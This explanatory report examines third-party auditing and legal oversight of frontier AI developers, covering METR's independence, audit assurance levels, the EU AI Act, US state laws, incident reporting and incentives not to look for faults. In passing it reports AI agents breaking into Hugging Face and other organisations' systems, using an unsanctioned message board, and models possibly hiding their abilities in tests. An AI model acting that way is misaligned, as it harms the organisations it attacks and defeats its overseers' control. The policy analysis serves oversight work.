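Gyges first points to personal ties that METR had itself disclosed. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

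The financial argument is more indirect. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Gyges also traces a connection through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR separated, and it funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

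Finally, METR has no legal authority over Anthropic. The company invited it in and can ask it to leave.

METR's rules partly protect its independence. It does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. In the November study, according to Bot Mutiny, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The precaution was sensible, but the episode shows that a developer can offer evaluators jobs as well as access.

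METR can also criticise redactions in public, as it did in November, when it noted that its willingness to do so might affect its future access to companies. That criticism and its severe October review of Anthropic's misalignment section are some evidence of independence. The remark about access also supports Gyges's point about who depends on whom.

The objection about the funding chain is the weakest, because it rests on a guess about a donor's intentions, and an investor in Anthropic may have good reasons to want strict scrutiny of the company. The objection about staff numbers is sound if METR is supposed to supervise the whole company. It has less force against a study of one question, since financial auditors also examine samples.

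An evaluator needs tokens to test a model, but METR also uses its free tokens for its own research and engineering, so losing them would hurt that work too. Personal ties are harder to dismiss, since friendship can affect judgement without anyone noticing. METR has disclosed its ties, but disclosure does not remove them.

The developer's power to end access is the most serious problem, because METR cannot remove it by adopting rules for itself. In the inequality above, refusing fees lowers *V* but does not remove the value of continued access. METR admits that its wish to maintain relationships affected the design of its pilot and how strongly it objected to redactions.

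Gyges is therefore right about the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor is backed by a government that can compel a bank to act, while METR can only find things out and publish some of them, which makes it a poor substitute for a regulator. It is still a useful source of information about Anthropic. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover an error in the company's first sabotage report, and METR's November study gave the public a less reassuring account of the company's pace.

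### Assurance levels and rules for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, so the proposal draws on practical experience, but some of its supporters could gain from a larger market for audits.

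The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Greater reliance on the company's information, and conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
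| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If only an audit at the highest level can rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet perform one, then a determined developer could have fooled the auditor in any present audit. It would be useful to include this warning in audit reports. The embedded teams of late 2026 appear to be moving towards AAL-2, because they receive more internal information, though several of their assignments cover only one question or one training run.

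An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence. Readers may be much less confident, because an auditor could examine everything needed for AAL-2 and then publish a report that omits most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public versions but want the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report. A regulator with the full report could tell the public whether the redactions matched the company's stated reasons without revealing the redacted material.

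Brundage and colleagues propose rules for independence that address several of the powers a developer may keep. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to observe a cooling-off period, which could reduce the influence of a possible job offer. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

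During an audit, the company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Auditors could define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerged, instead of checking only the tests the company had selected. A conclusion would lapse when an assumption behind it no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model.

The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements partly served as a check on the auditors. Accreditation alone would be weaker, because a well-qualified auditor can still be lenient to a client.

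### Research without the developer's permission

Some researchers avoid most of these difficulties by testing systems without asking the developer for access. They choose their own subjects, take no fee and publish what they like. For example, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again and found that all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. The first study apparently led the companies to improve their products, even though they had not commissioned it or controlled its publication.

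*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and three colleagues, argues that outside auditors need institutional support, including legal protection, better access and a body to oversee them. A developer has less control over an outsider who uses only a public product, but it can still end that person's access by closing the account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. The company said they had broken its privacy rules, and the researchers said it wanted to stop their work.

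Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, apply a similar argument to general-purpose AI. A company's terms of service may forbid tests that would expose a flaw, so a researcher who reports one risks losing her account or facing legal action. They recommend that developers promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. They also want standard forms for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer the flaw may affect, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

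Software companies already run programmes through which outside researchers report security flaws. These work partly because a researcher can publish if the company ignores her for long enough. AI flaws can be harder to handle, because a published method for extracting weapons advice may remain dangerous until several developers have fixed it, and a fix may be only partial. A coordinating body could set a publication deadline and withhold the most dangerous details, without letting any developer block publication permanently.

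Researchers who don't need a developer's permission have much less access. They cannot examine training records, internal messages or unreleased models. They could not have learned that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms unless a contractor had told them. If they wait for public launches, they may also not see a model until it is already being used to help build its successor. METR's November study recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models that the company never released.

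Anyone with enough computing power can inspect and retrain a model whose weights are downloadable, so outside auditors of these models depend less on the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. The only three without company involvement concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had released their weights. METR still could not see the developers' incident logs or learn which test results they had withheld.

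Independent researchers can still help readers judge evaluators who have inside access. If an embedded team approves a model's safeguards and a student with an ordinary account defeats them a week later, readers have reason to trust that team less the next time it publishes a redacted conclusion.

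## Duties imposed by law and public agreements

Researchers can test public products without permission, but they cannot make a company hand over its records, as governments can. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules on what AI developers must examine, report or publish about their own systems. In September 2026 six companies made related promises to the White House.

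The rules differ in how much discretion they leave the developer. Some specify what the developer must examine, and others specify what it must tell an authority or the public. A few require someone else to check its work.

| Rule | Must examine | Must report to an authority | Must publish | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Compliance with the Act | Serious incidents | Entry in an EU database | Rare, mainly for some biometric systems |
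| EU Code of Practice, most capable models (voluntary) | Systemic risks | Full risk report; serious incidents | Summaries, where necessary | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Catastrophic risks, as its own framework describes | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but faster | As in California | None |
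| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | As in California | As in New York | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Annual compliance audit |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Model safety, through an internal team | Nothing specified | Roadmap for safety controls | External auditor, with no date for finishing |

### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lets the provider, usually the developer, decide whether its system qualifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Under Article 6(3), a system with one of these uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

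A company that sells software for sorting job applications into folders by vacancy can reasonably claim the exemption. If the software also ranks the applicants in each folder, the claim is much weaker, because recruiters may read only the top few. The company decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but Article 6(4) requires it to write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any national authority that asks.

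Employers in New York City make a similar judgement under Local Law 144 but leave no public record of it. The EU register should let an authority pick a sample of companies that claimed the exemption and check their reasons. The European Commission first proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed it instead, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

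A provider that accepts the high-risk label usually also judges whether its system complies. Article 43 lets most providers of Annex III systems use "internal control", a procedure described in Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Annex VI does not prohibit the engineers who built the system from doing these checks, so the procedure need not amount to an internal audit. The main exception is for biometric systems, whose providers need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for this work, if they have not fully applied official technical standards.

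Authorities can inspect the documentation later, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Internal control is common in European product law and saves small firms the cost of an outside assessor. But if authorities never inspect a system, only its provider has checked it.

These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by Cuatrecasas, reports that the Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems that reach the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to release early. Which systems count as high-risk is also unsettled. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission issued new draft guidelines on how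 to classify systems around the time the Omnibus text became final.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

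That chapter requires independent outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. One lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. Roughly, this means the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that makes it riskier. The company makes the comparison, so a model that hides its abilities in tests could qualify.

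The company can also skip the evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible when few organisations can do the work, but the company also sets the terms of access, and unattractive terms make it more likely that nobody applies.

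The chapter comes close to requiring the internal audit function that Schuett proposed. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another independent body, that the company assesses and reduces risk adequately. The Code suggests a head of internal audit, supported by an audit team. Smaller companies can have the board make periodic assessments instead.

Signatories send their full risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can therefore still choose much of what the public learns, but they have less freedom to withhold findings from the authorities. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and to evaluate models itself or through independent experts it appoints. According to Orrick's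 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in the three state laws fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, the first of the three, requires these companies to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report their assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

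The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and the law requires the developer to follow it. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments because they are harder to break. A developer can change its framework but must publish the new version with a justification. A change like Anthropic's move from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" would therefore have to be public but would not need anyone's approval.

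*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The approach also produces evidence for later laws, while AI is changing so fast that detailed rules might soon be out of date. But SB 53 provides little for verification. The law firm Steptoe points out that the final law leaves out the third-party audits that earlier proposals would have required.

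New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), it differs in that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and developers must register with the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

Davis Polk also found that the New York law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce the ban. The state can penalise a large developer only for misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. If a company described a risk as "very low" while its internal evidence pointed to "high", New York might have no remedy under the Act, whereas Illinois could seek a penalty.

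The false-statement rules do not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. They can therefore cover concealment, but not the omission of a problem that the developer honestly and reasonably missed. Motivated judgement is a harder case because someone may sincerely believe an unreasonable conclusion, and a court would have to decide how much optimism is reasonable.

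### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, each large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. The company can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict what she copies or notes down. In her report, she must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. She must also describe her methods, the kinds of information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The company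 has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false readings under these same conditions.

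The audit's scope is also narrow. It tests whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. An Illinois auditor would have found the lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters only if the company's framework had promised filters on the affected platforms, or if the auditor had questioned the list of platforms while reviewing internal controls.

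Even the state normally receives a redacted report. The Act requires the developer to send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, and the developer can still make the permitted redactions when either asks for access to the report. Brundage and colleagues recommended that regulators see everything in some cases. The Illinois auditor sees the unredacted material, but no provision requires her to assess the developer's redactions to her report.

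The maximum penalty for failing to conduct an audit is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. For larger companies, the publicity matters more than the fine.

Other states are trying to improve the supply of auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 starts work on standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. Standards could stop developers from hiring incompetent auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient auditor on the register. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment may protect AI companies more than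 it protects people.

### Incidents below the reporting threshold

SB 53 was in force during the incidents of 2026, but it is doubtful that it required a report on any of them. The state laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
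- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the last of the four categories might apply. The agents used an unsanctioned message board during the attack, but lawyers could argue about whether they were deceiving OpenAI and whether the hacking test was designed to provoke such deception. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations but did not try to hide it from Anthropic. The lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters fits none of the four categories, because a broken safeguard is not an incident until harm follows.

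The reporting threshold is high partly by design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm, exempted false statements made in good faith and lowered the maximum penalty. A high threshold keeps trivial reports from overwhelming an office with few staff. But the definition leaves out events that hurt nobody, and most warnings of a catastrophe will come from such events.

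In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Even if the break-in had met the definition of an incident, the company could have held the transcript for those seven months without missing the deadline.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) in the California legislature on 7 December in response to these events, arguing that the public knows about recent losses of control mostly because companies chose to report them. The bill would expand the definition to cover incidents like those of the summer and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess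 catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to large developers, who would no longer choose their own. This resembles the Gujarat reform, but it is unclear how well the state can choose evaluators from so small a field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, provided its technical problems are fixed, and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what the law should have been. The bill has not passed, and Congress could override parts of it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years.

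### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that her company has not reported. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, a company may not use a contract to stop such an employee from telling the state, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish her for doing so. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, but she does not have to be right.

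Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director is not shared with that person. Anthropic's voluntary channel already has some of these features, but under the Illinois law the company would not be able to withdraw them at will.

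The definition of a covered employee leaves out people who may be well placed to notice a fault. An engineer on a product team who finds a filter turned off does not qualify if safety is not part of her job, and neither do contractors like those on Anthropic's feedback platforms. General whistleblower laws may protect some of them. The wording also suits reports of a hidden danger better than reports of a weak argument. A researcher who thinks her company's "low" rating rests on an easy test may be unable to point to a specific danger or a broken rule.

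Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. Protection is wider in the EU, where the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press.

### The White House accord

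*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. The accord had no deadlines until a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that followed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

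The deadline is for hiring auditors, and Stan points out that there is none for finishing the audit. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and agreeing on the scope later. Because the company hires the auditor, the audit would be a second-party one.

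The accord could still be useful because it covers Meta, which rejected the EU Code, and comes a year before the Illinois audits begin. Its public dates also make a failure easy to see. If a company announces that it has hired an auditor, journalists can ask who the auditor is, what she may examine and whether she can publish, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### Compelling a company to hand over its findings

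Requests without legal force have had limited success. Anthropic did not release its incident logs to Rep. Casar and told a committee of the House of Commons that it could not provide METR's unredacted study. Two American cases will show whether legal powers achieve more.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

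The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in any industry, so it doesn't need an AI statute to seek a developer's internal records. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work while its own tests show that they fail, the claim may be deceptive. The FTC therefore has a reason to compare public statements with internal records, which outsiders can rarely do. But a company can contest a demand for records, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce it. The FTC normally keeps the documents it obtains confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

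California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. The state is likely to seek OpenAI's internal assessments in particular, because what staff wrote could help show what the company could foresee.

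Both cases are unresolved, but the second illustrates how a developer's internal safety research could be used against it. If a safety researcher had warned in a memo that agents might escape from a test environment, the memo would be among the state's best evidence. If nobody had studied the question, the state would have to argue that OpenAI should have known of the risk, which is harder to prove.

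### The incentive not to know

The main objection to rules that rely on a company's own findings is that the company may look for fewer problems or write less down if a written finding could lead to a lawsuit. The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that some lawyers already advised clients against audits for this reason.

Let *p* be the chance that a system has a certain serious fault, *c* the cost of looking for it and *f* the cost of fixing it. Let *K* be the extra legal cost of having found it, for instance because the finding later appears in court. If the company doesn't look, there is a chance *h* that someone else exposes the fault, and the company then loses *L*. Assume that a search always finds the fault and that the repair works. Looking is cheaper when:

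*c* + *p* × (*f* + *K*) < *p* × *h* × *L*

Suppose that *p* is 20%, *h* is 30%, and the costs in millions of dollars are *c* = 1, *f* = 5 and *L* = 40. On average, not looking costs $2.4 million, and looking costs $2 million plus a fifth of *K*, the legal costs added by a written finding. The company will therefore look only if *K* is less than $2 million. If outside testing and inspections raised *h* to 60%, it would look as long as *K* was less than $14 million. A government can therefore encourage companies to look by reducing the legal costs that findings add or by making it riskier not to look.

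In the model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), forcing companies to disclose what they know helps consumers if the companies' knowledge is fixed. But companies may learn less under such a rule, because they can no longer stay silent about a bad result. The same holds if companies are liable only for negligence. The problem disappears under strict liability, because a company then pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, and can't save money by staying ignorant. This theoretical result assumes that courts can trace the harm to the product and that the company can pay. Both assumptions are doubtful for a catastrophe involving AI.

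A company that wants to examine its system without creating evidence that could be used against it can also have its lawyers direct the audit. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees' answers to a company's lawyers, though not to the underlying facts. An analysis that a lawyer commissions to advise the company on its liability is often privileged, but a test log does not become privileged just because a lawyer has read it.

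Fear of having to disclose findings in court can weaken an investigation, as it has in cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation and may tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, in case a court later orders disclosure. These precautions help protect companies in court but make it harder for their own engineers to learn from the breach. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

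An AI company could do the same with a risk report. Anthropic's internal reviewers wrote down their disagreements and published them, but it would be hard to stay this open if a plaintiff quoted every criticism. No comparable study has measured how common legal control of audits is at AI developers. Despite the risk, companies also have reasons to keep good records. Engineers need them, and a company that destroys or avoids evidence can look worse in court than one that found a fault and fixed it.

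### Evidence from environmental audits

American environmental regulators have dealt for decades with factories' fear that inspectors will use the results of self-audits against them. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy, revised in 2000, that rewards companies for finding, disclosing and correcting their own violations. If a company meets all nine conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation. One condition is that the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme. A company that meets only the other eight still gets a 75% reduction in that part of the penalty. Companies must normally disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

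Companies used the policy, but Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations they disclosed were typically more minor than those the EPA found itself. Many of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have found serious violations and fixed them without disclosing them, or they may not have looked for them. The data could not show which, and a reader of an AI developer's risk report faces the same difficulty.

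Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. This fits the inequality above, because a company that expects an inspection has less to gain from ignorance. It also suggests that leniency works best alongside enforcement.

The companies that did disclose seem to have been sincere. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved, while regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. Companies that volunteer may already be planning to improve, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

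Many states went further than the EPA and made environmental audits privileged, so courts and regulators could not use them. The EPA opposed this. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that such laws led companies to audit more. If that is right, audit privilege keeps evidence from courts and regulators without increasing the number of audits.

### Remedies and their objections

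An AI regulator could copy the EPA's policy and reduce penalties for developers that promptly report their own failures. A developer that found its filters off would then have a reason to tell the regulator before a contractor did. The EPA's experience suggests that the regulator might receive many trivial reports and few serious ones. A discount also works only if there is a penalty to reduce, and few AI laws define a violation as clearly as an emissions limit does. Even where a penalty applies, a discount on a $1 million fine would give a company with billions in revenue little reason to report. Private lawsuits are the larger threat, and a regulator's leniency does not prevent them.

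A duty to test addresses the problem more directly, because a company can no longer avoid liability by not looking for dangers. The AI Act imposes this duty on developers of the most capable models, and California's proposed bill would extend it to models in internal use. But good tests are hard to specify. A company that expects a bad result can choose an easy test and still comply with the law, and a list of required tests will leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. The duty would work better if someone else chose some of the tests and repeated a sample of the company's own, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

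Confidential filing reduces the harm a finding does to the company, because the company can tell the authorities without telling the public. Illinois exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and unredacted audit reports from its freedom of information law. Aviation has had a stronger version since 1976. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them for punishment. The reports have revealed hazards that no single airline would have noticed.

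The public and other developers gain much less from a confidential filing unless the authority shares what it learns. Illinois plans to publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents from January 2029. But there are so few large developers that a useful description may identify the company, so the state may have to remove the details that another developer would need to find the same fault.

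Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell whether the authority is doing its job. State auditors could show how much New York City had missed when enforcing its hiring law partly because the bias audits were public. If the filings are confidential, someone independent of both the regulator and the developers needs the right to inspect a sample of them.
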